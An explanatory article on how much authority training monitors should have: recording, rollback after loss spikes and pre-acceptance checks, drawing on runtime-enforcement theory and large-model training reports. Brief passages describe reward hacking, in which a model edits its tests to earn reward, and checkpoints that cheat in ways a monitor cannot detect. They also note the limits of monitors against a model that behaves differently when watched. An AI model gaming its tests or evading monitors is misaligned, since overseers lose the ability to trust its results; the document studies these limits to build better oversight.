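# How much authority a training monitor should have: recording, correcting after a failure, and intervening in advance

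## What a training monitor is and what powers it can be given

A training monitor is a component that tracks a machine-learning model during training. It is separate from the optimizer, the algorithm that changes the model, and reads measurements from the training run. Some monitors only keep a record. Others can stop the run, return it to an earlier state or change its settings. Engineers want monitors because training is long and can go wrong partway, either because numerical values grow out of control or because the model learns something unintended. People still do much of this work. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) notes that Meta's language model OPT needed at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures, and that its engineers chose by hand which saved copy to resume from when training diverged. If software is to take over such work, engineers have to decide how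 much it may do, and when.

### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts those weights in many small steps. At each step the run draws a batch, which is a small group of examples, and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the model's outputs on the batch get worse. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The optimizer moves the weights the other way. In its plainest form the step is

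θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. A learning rate that is too small wastes computation. One that is too large carries the weights beyond the region where the gradient was a good guide, and the loss may jump.

Most optimizers in use also store information from past steps. AdamW, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale each new step. These averages are part of the optimizer state, and a single abnormal gradient affects them for many steps after the batch that caused it. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) writes the state of a run as a pair, Xₜ = (θₜ, ωₜ), where θₜ is the weights and ωₜ is the optimizer state, and treats each step as a proposal for a new pair. A checkpoint saves both,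 because repairing a run by restoring only the weights would leave the abnormal gradient in the averages.

The training described so far uses a fixed collection of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, produces its own examples by acting. Each result is scored with a reward, and training uses the scored attempts to update the model. OpenAI's teaching text *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* explains that the data must come from the most recent policy, so they change whenever the weights do. It also explains that the quantity called the loss in this setting gives the right gradient at the current weights but does not measure performance, and has no connection to performance after one step of gradient descent.

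In ordinary training, an engineer looks first at the loss curve, but a falling loss is a poor guide to how a reinforcement-learning run is going, so a monitor there has to read rewards, evaluation scores and samples of behaviour. Damage also spreads differently than in ordinary training, because a bad update produces a worse policy, which collects worse data for the next update to learn from.

### A rule from measurements to actions

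The measurements that a run sends out are its telemetry. Write yₜ for the telemetry at step t and hₜ = (y₁, …, yₜ) for everything up to that point. A monitor is then a rule M that maps the history to an action:

aₜ = M(hₜ), with aₜ in A

The set A contains the actions the monitor can take, always including doing nothing. The monitor's authority consists of A together with limits on how large each action may be and whose consent it needs. The rule takes the whole history because a single reading is seldom enough to judge a run. For example, a loss of 4 may be healthy at step 100 but a sign of serious failure at step 100,000.

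Under this definition, M can be a threshold, a statistical test or a language model. *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) uses a language model and describes a monitoring channel that carries telemetry out of the run and a control channel that carries changes back in. If an engineer removes the control channel but keeps the monitoring channel, M can still detect problems equally well but has no effect on the model being trained.

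Three monitor designs differ in what triggers them to act. In *detached observation*, the monitor only records and has no way to change the run. In *reactive correction*, it acts after detecting a failure. In *predictive intervention*, it acts on a forecast of failure or on a sign that tends to precede one, and the time between the warning and the failure is called the lead time.

These powers differ in timing. A monitor's scope, meaning how much it may do when it acts, is a separate matter. The command list of Zhang and colleagues' system, an open-source control server for live training runs, illustrates the range. A person or a program can order an extra evaluation, pause the run, end it, load an earlier checkpoint, change the learning rate or other optimizer settings, replace or remix the training data, and reinitialise a layer of the network. All of these commands go through the same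 server. Once such a control channel exists, extending a monitor's scope from pausing the run to rewriting the weights takes little engineering, so the limit has to come from a decision about permissions.

The table crosses timing with scope.

| Scope | No trigger | Trigger: a detected failure | Trigger: a forecast of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Log the loss at every step | Mark the failure in the log | Write the forecast in the log |
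| Alert | – | Tell an engineer that the loss has diverged | Tell an engineer that it probably will |
| Halt or roll back | – | Stop, or restore the last good checkpoint | Pause before the expected failure |
| Change the recipe | – | Lower the learning rate after a spike | Lower it when a precursor appears |
| Change the reward, data or weights | – | Rewrite the reward after finding that the model exploits it | Rewrite the reward because exploitation looks likely |

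An alert is close to detached observation because no software acts on it to change the training run. But a person who sees the alert may change the run, so it counts as an action, the smallest a monitor can take.

A monitor's influence over the finished model comes from its scope, meaning what it is allowed to change, so the monitors in the right-hand column are not necessarily the most powerful. Suppose one monitor can only warn an engineer 1,000 steps before trouble, while another notices trouble 1,000 steps late but can then rewrite the reward. If the first gives ten false warnings, it interrupts the engineer ten times, and the weights come out exactly as they would have without it. If the second makes one false detection at step 40,000 of a 100,000-step run, the model trains towards a different goal for 60,000 steps. When both are right, the early warning still does nothing if nobody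 reads it, while the late monitor changes what the model learns. The early monitor may well be more useful, but it has less power over the model.

A monitor that has one of the powers in the table need not have all the weaker ones. One monitor might be allowed to change the data mixture but not to stop the run, and another the reverse. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, met a similar problem in computer security and arranged the possible actions in a lattice according to the monitor's control over them. In a lattice, two items can both rank above a third without either ranking above the other, so it suits training controls better than a single ranking does. Reward coefficients, for instance, are hard to rank. Rao and Advani put them on the same list of adjustable settings as the learning rate, with limits on each, and keep weights, code and the task objective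 off it. But lowering the coefficient on a robot's collision penalty changes what the robot learns to do in a way that lowering the learning rate need not.

### Cases near the border

Gradient clipping is a routine safeguard and part of the training recipe, not a monitor. When the gradient's length exceeds a threshold c, the training code shrinks the gradient to length c before the optimizer uses it. Clipping acts on a measurement, as a monitor can, and Or describes it as preventive. But it is a step in computing the update, it uses only the current gradient, and it involves no judgement that the run has failed or will fail. A program that tracked the gradient's length for a thousand steps and then changed c would be a monitor, and Zhang and colleagues' system permits this.

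A fixed learning-rate schedule fails the definition for another reason, which is that it does not respond to telemetry. In Rao and Advani's language-model experiment, the default schedule lowers the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ along a cosine curve over 10,000 steps. People choose such a curve partly because they expect trouble without it, but they make that prediction before the run begins. The rate at step 6,000 depends only on the step number, not on anything that happened in the first 5,999 steps. An engineer who sees the loss oscillate and lowers the rate in response uses the same control with the same scope, but bases the action on telemetry.

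Early stopping qualifies as a training monitor because it reads telemetry, sits outside the optimizer and can halt the run. The usual version measures the loss on held-out examples at intervals, ends the run when that loss has not improved for a set number of checks, and keeps the best earlier checkpoint. It is reactive correction with a narrow scope, since it responds to a deterioration that has already shown up in the measurements, although one could argue that it is predictive because its purpose is to avoid the worse model that further training would give. It is also a serious competitor to more elaborate designs. Rao and Advani trained a small model on only 2,000 children's stories, and its loss on the training text fell to 0.118 while its loss on held-out stories climbed to 1.971, about three times the 0.663 of a model trained on 20,000. They tested a language-model supervisor on this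 failure and concede that an ordinary early-stopping rule could have dealt with it too.

The hardest case to classify is a check that rejects an update before it enters the run. Or's controller lets the optimizer propose new weights, measures their loss on a probe set of 16 examples, and discards them if that loss is too far above its recent average. The controller acts before the failure in the sense that the bad update never enters the accepted run. But it doesn't forecast the failure, because it measures the loss of candidate weights that already exist. Or's own description supports both readings, since it says that the controller evaluates updates before acceptance and that the mechanism excludes them after the optimizer has proposed them.

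A workable way to tell reactive correction from advance intervention is to ask how someone could check the trigger. Anyone can verify a detection immediately by measuring the same weights again, but checking a forecast requires letting the run continue undisturbed, which an intervention prevents. By this test, the rejected update is reactive correction with an unusually short delay.

### Failures in the numbers and failures in behaviour

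All of this assumes that somebody can say what counts as a failure. This is fairly easy for numerical failures. The loss spikes, the gradient norm grows by orders of magnitude, or a weight becomes NaN (not a number). The run already computes these quantities, and higher values are worse, as expected. The overfitted story model is slightly harder, because its training loss kept improving and the failure showed only on held-out examples.

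Behavioural failures are harder still, because the measured quantity may improve. For example, a model that earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests might discover how to edit the tests. This is reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The gradients can look normal and the reward curve excellent. A monitor with the rule "roll back when reward drops sharply" would do nothing while the hack spread. If an engineer then repaired the tests, the reward would drop and the monitor would restore a checkpoint from when the model was editing them.

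Detecting a behavioural failure therefore requires a measurement that does not change when the reward does. In Rao and Advani's robotics experiment, the supervisor may change the coefficients of the reward, but the definitions of success and collision used in evaluation stay fixed, so a policy cannot appear to improve merely because the supervisor has changed how the reward counts a collision. Such a definition can be written in one line for a simulated arm that must reach a target without touching an obstacle. For a language model that writes software or advises people, it may need the judgement of a human or another model, in which case a "detected failure" is a judgement that could be wrong.

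### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Computer scientists studied the powers of monitors well before anyone attached one to a neural network, in work on running programs that nobody fully trusts. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that see a program's steps one at a time and have a single power, to terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, meaning roughly a rule that some bad thing never happens. Three conditions define the class. The rule must judge each execution separately. Any violation must show after finitely many steps. And once a partial execution τ has broken the rule, no continuation may mend it:

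if τ is unacceptable, then τ followed by σ is unacceptable, for every σ

A monitor that can only halt a run can enforce a safety property, such as "the loss never exceeds 10." It cannot make a run succeed, so it cannot enforce "the model eventually reaches a held-out loss below 2." A run that has not reached that loss might still get there, and halting it will not help. Halting too readily does not violate a safety property, so a monitor that ends every run at step one enforces all of them. A record of prevented failures therefore means little without a count of the good runs that the monitor also ended.

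Schneider gives the control of information flow as an example of a policy that, because of the first condition, no such monitor can enforce exactly. Whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other executions. The requirement that a model behave the same whether or not a monitor watches it also involves comparing two runs. By the same reasoning, a monitor that observes only one of them cannot establish that the model meets this requirement, however good its telemetry.

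*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert new ones, or do both. In training, suppression resembles dropping an update, and insertion resembles adding a corrective step. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of an execution that already obeys the rule. Under the strictest version of transparency, where a lawful program must pass through action by action, and with no prior limits on what the program can do, the extra powers make no difference, and all these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties.

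The same reason applies to loss spikes. A run that looks bad at this step might recover by itself within twenty steps, or it might not. Intervening risks altering a run that would have been fine, while waiting risks letting a bad one through. Being able to edit the run doesn't tell the monitor which case it is facing. Ligatti and colleagues found that wider powers become useful once the monitor may replace an execution with an equivalent one. For example, it can suppress an unauthenticated login when a proper login that follows would have made the first one redundant. No theorem establishes whether a training run that skipped one batch is equivalent to one that didn't, so this has to be tested by experiment.

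Training allows some reversals that this theory does not. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a program cannot "un-access" a file, but a training run with a good checkpoint can undo an update to its weights. Undoing the update does not recover the computation used, or recall a message that an agent sent to the outside world during a reinforcement-learning episode. Other assumptions of the theory still apply. Schneider requires that the monitor be able to stop whatever produces the violation. He notes that a limit in seconds can be unenforceable even when the same limit in execution steps is enforceable, because the monitor cannot stop time. He also requires isolation, so that the monitored program cannot write to the monitor's state.

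Schneider left open how much power a monitor would gain from information about future execution. *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2016) gives one answer. Its monitor can only delay or block events, and it uses prediction to shorten the delays rather than to step in sooner. Suppose that a file must end in a special character to be valid. An ordinary monitor must hold back every character until the ending arrives. A monitor with a model of the writing program can release each character at once if every continuation the model allows leads to a valid file. Without a model of the program, the predictive monitor works like an ordinary one.

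Foresight makes a monitor more permissive in this framework. The equivalent in training would be leaving a run alone because a spike is forecast to pass. But Pinisetty and colleagues' guarantee depends on a model that covers every sequence the program can produce, and on all of those sequences eventually becoming acceptable. Nobody has such a model of a large training run. Forecasts about a run can be wrong, so a monitor that relies on them will sometimes wait through a spike that ruins the run.

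## Monitors that only record

In detached observation, a monitor only produces a record. How useful the record is depends on which measurements the monitor collects and how often. Some measurements require many orders of magnitude more resources than others.

### What a recorder collects

A run computes its loss and its gradient norm (the length of the gradient) at every step anyway, so recording them adds almost no work. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes training an open language model with 70 billion weights at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team tracked both numbers and the parameter norm, which is the length of the vector formed by all the weights. Storing three numbers for each of the run's 1.25 million steps takes 15 megabytes, at four bytes per number.

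When a monitor records a value can matter more than the overhead of recording it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the same team's report on six later models, gives the gradient norm before clipping. In the first phase of training the largest model, about 1.5% of steps had their gradients clipped to a norm of 1.0. A monitor that recorded the norm after clipping would have logged 1.0 on all of those steps, whether the original norm was 1.1 or 50.

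Measuring loss on a probe set takes some extra computation because the model has to process examples it doesn't learn from. The K2 Team's 70-billion-weight run used 1,200 sequences of text per step. Or's controller used 16 probe examples. Processing 16 more sequences after each step would add about 0.4% to the run's computation, based on the usual estimate that computing gradients takes twice as much work as computing outputs.

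Evaluations take far more computation because the model has to write out its answers. The K2 Team scored that model's checkpoints on 19 benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule). It allowed up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and on some benchmarks it averaged the results of 64 attempts per question because sampled answers vary. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so evaluating one checkpoint on it could take up to 63 million tokens.

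Teams therefore evaluate at wide intervals, and a single reading can be hard to interpret. In a later stage of training, the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights dropped about 28 points on a general knowledge test and 15 on a set of school mathematics problems at one checkpoint. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. Someone watching only the loss would have missed the drop. The drop doesn't prove that the model got worse, though, because scoring can also go wrong. In *K2-V2*, accuracy on the same mathematics problems rose from 68.0 to 76.4 between two stages under a standard prompt, but fell from 78.1 to 60.7 under a prompt that asked the model to reason first. A monitor allowed to roll back training when a score fell would have done so only under the second prompt.

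A neural network's internal activations are the numbers its layers compute while turning an input into an output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how these networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers train small classifiers to extract information from a layer's activations, such as the grammatical role of a word. They also urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

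Recording all activations would take too much storage. The K2 Team's model has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 13 terabytes per training step. Recording activations for only the last token of each of 16 probe sequences would take 21 megabytes. Saving a checkpoint is often better, because researchers can load it later and compute whichever activations they want.

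Checkpoints are also large. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes. The team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, deletes older ones over time and usually keeps one per 5,000 steps for evaluation. Over the 450,000 steps of the model's main training phase, keeping the weights from every 250 steps would take about 1.4 petabytes, while keeping one copy per 5,000 steps takes 68 terabytes. Storing the optimizer state adds to either figure.

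Transcripts in reinforcement learning take little space to store but a long time to read. If each training step uses 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens, for example, the text fills about 40 megabytes, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 500 hours to read it. So people read samples or have another model read for them. The monitor also has to save transcripts as they are generated, because a checkpoint can produce new attempts but can't reproduce the ones that shaped the next update, particularly if they involved outside tools.

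### When recording disturbs the system

A recorder without a control channel can still affect a system through the resources they share. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services suffered major disruption between 3:16 PM and 7:38 PM Pacific time. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new telemetry service that overwhelmed the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *13th December 2024* (2024), every machine ran operations whose load grew with the size of the cluster. If each of N machines does work proportional to N, the total grows as N², so a test on a cluster a tenth of the size would show only a hundredth of the load.

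That outage hit the systems that serve finished models to users, but recorders can also interfere with training. When thousands of processors wait for one another at every step, a recorder that slows one machine slows the whole run, though it doesn't change the weights. A subtler problem occurs when evaluation code draws from the same random-number generator as training. Each draw changes the numbers that training receives next, so the run ends with different weights than it would have without the recorder. Evaluating saved checkpoints on separate machines avoids both problems.

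### What open records have made possible

Detailed public records of large training runs were rare before 2023. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and released 154 checkpoints of each and a tool that reconstructs the exact batch used at any step. The earlier model families they surveyed had at most 30 available checkpoints per model, and several had only one. Pythia models trained on the same dataset also processed it in the same order, so data order can't explain differences between sizes.

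Researchers used these records to answer questions that they could not have answered from finished models alone. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training order did not affect how likely a model was to memorise it, which suggests that moving a sensitive text earlier or later would not protect it. They also found that models with at least 2.8 billion weights did better on tasks whose terms appeared often in the training data, but only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training.

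In a third experiment, the team tested an intervention without changing the original run. Starting from saved checkpoints, they retrained the last 7% or 21% of the run with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Good records therefore let researchers compare what happened with what would have happened under a different action, which is some of the evidence a more powerful monitor would need.

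Outside researchers have used the same checkpoints for their own studies. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) tracks models' ability to repeat material from earlier in a text across 18 checkpoints at eight model sizes. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) tracks the distribution of the weights across 143 checkpoints.

The K2 Team has extended this openness to larger models. Anyone can load checkpoints from each stage of the December 2025 model by name from LLM360's *K2-V2* page, and the technical report comes with the training history and data. For an earlier K2 model, LLM360 published checkpoints from two loss spikes, each paired with a normal checkpoint for comparison.

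A monitor should also record failed branches. When a team returns to a checkpoint and continues from there, the steps it abandons are not part of the final model's history. In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, 184 of 267 spike episodes happened on such branches. A log of only the surviving path would have included just 83, making the run look about three times as stable as it was. The full log also let the team test whether the gradient norm predicts spikes, and they found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike.

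### Why an unused measurement is worth more

The main argument for detachment is that a measurement stays an independent test as long as it never influences training. Suppose that a test set has n questions drawn independently from the kind that matters. Let p be a model's true accuracy on questions of that kind and p̂ its accuracy on the test set. If nobody used the set to produce or choose the model, then for any margin τ

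P(|p̂ − p| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²)

With 10,000 questions, the chance of an error of 2 points or more is at most 0.0007. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) stresses that such guarantees require the model to be independent of the held-out data. Once a monitor intervenes based on the score, the model is no longer independent of that data.

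The other argument for monitors that only record is reproducibility. A run without interventions follows from its code, starting weights, random seeds and data order, so another team can repeat it from a short description. If a monitor has changed the learning rate 40 times, the description must include every change and the step at which it happened. A monitor that only records removes this source of variation, but others remain, so a repeat may still not match exactly. When the K2 Team repeatedly resumed its largest run from one saved checkpoint, five of the six attempts that reached a certain point spiked there, at steps that differed by up to four, and the sixth did not spike.

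### How influence returns through people

Even when a monitor cannot control training, people can read its log and change the run themselves. The K2 Team had planned to lower the learning rate of its 70-billion-weight model to zero, but the loss and the parameter norm stalled once the rate dropped below 1% of its peak, so the team held it at that level. This decision did not compromise the independence of any test set, because neither measurement comes from held-out data. In the later project, however, *K2-Horizon* states that evaluation findings also inform later data and training stages. Dwork and colleagues count stopping-condition checks and an analyst's decisions as reuse of held-out data, just like automatic tuning.

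Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured score tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is. Suppose a run leaves 100 checkpoints, all with a true score of 70, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1 point. A benchmark with one attempt per question needs about 2,100 questions to reach that standard error. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 points, so the chosen checkpoint would appear to score about 72.5 on average. On fresh questions it would average 70. The inflation is about 1.5 points with 10 checkpoints and about 3.2 with 1,000.

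Real checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the errors in any two scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 1.25 points. Real checkpoints also differ in quality. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are again independent, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. Choosing by score is still sensible in that case, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as though it had not been used to choose. The K2 Team avoided this choice in five of its six models by averaging several late checkpoints, taken at fixed intervals, for the hand-over from the main training phase to the next stage.

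When people use a monitor's records to choose a checkpoint, the one with the lowest measured cheating rate may not be the most honest. If 100 checkpoints all cheat on 5% of tasks and the monitor measures each rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.5%. If some checkpoints cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, choosing the lowest rate also systematically favours them. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training directly on the monitor's verdicts, but it exists even when no software connects the monitor to training.

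Reusing a held-out set many times can inflate its accuracy estimate far more than using it for a single choice. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise. The labels were also random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored above 63% on the held-out set, because each check revealed a little about that set and the classifier combined this information. A team that looks at a few curves extracts much less information, so its error would typically be smaller than the 13 points in this simulation.

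Counting the information released puts a bound on the harm. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the answers an analyst has seen fit into k bits, the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. If a team consults the 10,000-question test ten times during a run and learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, that factor is at most 1,024. The bound on the probability of a 2-point error then rises from 0.0007 to 0.69, which is almost no guarantee, but the bound for a 3-point error is still only about 0.00003. These are worst-case bounds, so the real risk may be far lower.

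Their algorithm, Thresholdout, automatically limits use of the held-out data. It compares a submitted model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training score. If they don't, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added, and uses up part of a fixed budget. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false 63% result. A recorder could protect an evaluation in the same way, using the public half of a benchmark for the first score and keeping the other half private. This would need thousands of questions, so a competition with 30 problems is far too small.

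### What doing nothing costs

A monitor that only records lets a failed run continue. Suppose a run uses 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each. Its loss diverges at 11 p.m., the monitor logs every step of the failure, and an engineer reads the log at 8 a.m. The nine hours in between cost $18,000 and produce nothing useful.

By morning, the storage system may also have deleted the most recent healthy checkpoints. At 10 seconds per step, the run completes another 3,240 steps overnight. If the system keeps the ten latest checkpoints, saved 250 steps apart, plus one every 5,000 steps, the ten latest reach back only 2,500 steps and all date from after the failure. The engineer then has to use an older checkpoint, and may have to repeat up to 14 hours of good training at a further cost of up to $28,000. With reward hacking, the engineer might see an excellent reward curve in the morning and let the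 run continue for days. With the diverging loss, an alert that brought someone to the screen within half an hour would cut the cost of compute wasted after the failure to $1,000 and preserve the healthy checkpoints, but it would also wake that person for spikes that would have passed on their own.

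## Correcting after a failure: skipped batches, rollback and rejected updates

A monitor that corrects a run by itself has to distinguish loss spikes that need action from those that will pass, and then decide how much of the run to undo.

### Detecting a spike

The loss falls over a run and varies from batch to batch, so no single number separates normal from abnormal throughout. *K2-V2* and *K2-Horizon* therefore compare each step with recent history. Write Lₜ for the training loss at step t, and mₜ for the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. Each loss in the window lies some distance from its own running median, and the median of those distances is MADₜ, the median absolute deviation. The standardised deviation is

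zₜ = (Lₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ)

and the K2 Team counts a step as a spike if zₜ > 5. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the noise follows a normal distribution. Medians hardly move when a few values are extreme, so one spike does not hide the next, as it could if the formula used means. An episode runs from the first step with z above 5 until z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

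In one example from the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped for a single step from about 0.89 to 1.07, a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012, and the threshold of 5 was near a loss of 0.95. Normally distributed noise would cross that threshold about once in 3.5 million steps. The run had 154 episodes in the 450,000 steps that led to the final model, so such noise can't account for them.

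The K2 Team used z to count spikes afterwards. Its live monitor uses a simpler rule: every loss in a short window of steps must exceed one threshold, and at least one must exceed a higher threshold. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the monitor automatically rolls back training if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 in at least one of them. It only sends a notification if the loss stays above 0.95 for five consecutive steps and exceeds 0.99 in at least one.

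These thresholds are absolute, so someone has to reset them whenever the normal loss changes. In that run, the loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second, which used a different data mixture. Under the old thresholds, ordinary steps in the new phase would nearly always have met the 0.97 condition, and a single noisy step above 1.2 would have triggered a rollback.

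### Narrow and wide spikes

The rule waits for ten steps because a spike's duration is a better guide to harm than its height. In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the median episode on the path to the final model peaked at a z of about 17, but half of these episodes lasted four steps or fewer. The single-step jump to 1.07 did not affect training. A longer excursion began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The loss was still above its baseline more than 400 steps after the rise began, when the K2 Team abandoned that branch. Training resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same steps without trouble.

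The evidence that wide spikes damage the finished model comes from engineers' experience with production runs. *K2-V2* reports that they sometimes hurt performance on later tasks. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes narrow spikes as nearly harmless but says that wide ones can push benchmark scores towards random guessing. That report, from Ant Group, covers two language models, the larger with 290 billion weights. A controlled test would continue two copies of a run from the same spike, correct only one, and compare the finished models.

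A test of how many steps a spike lasts also delays the monitor's response. By the time a spike has lasted ten steps, the optimizer has applied ten suspect updates, so the monitor has to undo updates as well as stop training.

### Skipping data and going back

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, describes an early version of the remedy. The loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return at that point. When they trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike, so the data alone did not cause the spikes.

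The Ling Team similarly says that spikes typically come from particular combinations of data and optimizer state, and it automated the response. When its system detects a spike, it skips the update and randomly mixes the examples back into later batches so that the model still learns from them. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate for that step. This monitor has more authority than one that can only roll back, because it can change both the order of the data and the learning rate.

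*Every FLOP Counts* shows a smoother training loss after the change and reports no wide spikes after the team combined these measures with others that stabilise the model itself. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from skipping updates.

The K2 Team's monitors return the run to a checkpoint without changing the data or settings. With *K2-V2*, a severe spike near step 464,000 led to an automatic restart and a message to the engineers. *K2-Horizon* reports the number of restarts and rollbacks for six later models. It defines a restart as a return to the latest checkpoint, and a rollback as anything that rewinds the run by more than the 250-step checkpoint interval. The table covers initial training, and its counts include rollbacks that engineers ordered manually.

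| Model (weights) | Steps | Spike episodes on the final path | Spike episodes on abandoned branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
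| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

Two of the six models account for 83 of the 105 rollbacks. The 3.7-billion-weight model had more than 200 spike episodes and needed one rollback, so a monitor that rolled back at every z above 5 would have interrupted that run hundreds of times for little or no benefit. The largest model needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase. The K2 Team suspects that the training recipe caused part of the trouble. In the smallest model, whose learning rate decayed throughout, 91% of the spike episodes came in the first 40% of the run. The others held the learning rate at its peak, and their spikes continued until late in training.

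Automatic rollback can also get stuck. Near step 199,555 of the largest run's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Most attempts from that checkpoint spiked again at nearly the same place. Rolling back further, to step 196,000, got the run past that point, but new spikes followed a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520, the run returned to the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times and moved on only after a rollback to step 200,000.

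The monitor has no limit on how many times it can resume from the same checkpoint. The K2 Team chose this deliberately, because repeated failures at one step are a sign to an engineer that the checkpoint is suspect. The monitor has authority over routine restarts, but the engineer decides how far back to go. This requires someone to be watching the run, since forty failed attempts would use almost 17 hours if each took 25 minutes to fail and relaunch.

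Restoring a checkpoint works for a loss spike because the spike depends partly on chance. Small numerical differences build up over thousands of replayed steps, so the same batches are applied to slightly different weights. Reward hacking has a more stable cause, which is that the environment rewards the hack. A restored policy still trains in that environment and will probably find the hack again. If it has a 30% chance of finding the hack in every 1,000 steps, it has less than a 3% chance of getting through the next 10,000 steps without finding it. A lasting correction requires someone to repair the tests or the reward, which takes wider authority than restoring a checkpoint.

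### What a rollback costs

A rollback loses the work done between the last usable checkpoint and the failure, the work done between the failure and its detection, and the time needed to relaunch. *K2-V2* gives the rule for choosing the checkpoint. If the run saves one every I steps and a spike begins at step t, the monitor returns to

I × ⌊t / I⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With I = 250 and t = 199,555, this gives 199,500. On average the spike begins halfway between checkpoints, so the run loses 125 steps of good work.

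The monitor described in *K2-Horizon* reads the loss every 30 minutes, so the next reading comes an average of 15 minutes after a failure. For the same example run, which completes a step in 10 seconds and costs $2,000 an hour, those 15 minutes add 90 steps, bringing the total to 215 steps, or about 36 minutes. With 10 minutes to relaunch, the rollback costs about $1,500. At the same prices, a rollback of 4,217 steps, the deepest in the largest K2-Horizon run, would cost more than $23,000.

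Saving checkpoints five times as often would recover about 17 of those 46 minutes but would not shorten the wait for detection. The long interval between readings may also lead the monitor to discard a run that has apparently recovered, because it examines the last 35 minutes of losses and may find a wide spike that ended 20 minutes ago.

Correcting a behavioural failure usually takes more compute because evaluations are further apart. If a model passes one evaluation but fails the next, the team doesn't know when the problem began. Returning to the last checkpoint that passed discards all the training since then, including the good steps, unless the team first evaluates the checkpoints in between to find a later one that passes.

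### Checking each update before accepting it

Much of this problem comes from delay. Or's runtime stability controller, described in a manuscript that has not been peer reviewed, removes most of the delay by testing every update before it takes effect. The controller first measures the loss of the initial weights on its probe set of 16 examples and uses this value as the reference ŷ₀. It also saves a snapshot of the weights θ and the optimizer state ω. It then does the following at each step t.

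1. The optimizer starts from the current state (θₜ, ωₜ) and proposes new weights θ′ together with a new optimizer state ω′.
2. The controller computes y(θ′), the average loss of the proposed weights on the probe set.
3. It subtracts the reference to get the innovation, vₜ = y(θ′) − ŷₜ.
4. If vₜ is no larger than a threshold ε, the controller accepts the proposal. The new weights and optimizer state become current, the snapshot becomes a copy of them, and the reference moves a fraction α of the way towards the new measurement: ŷₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)ŷₜ + α y(θ′).
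5. If vₜ is larger than ε, the controller discards the proposal. It restores the weights and the optimizer state from the snapshot and leaves the reference as it was.

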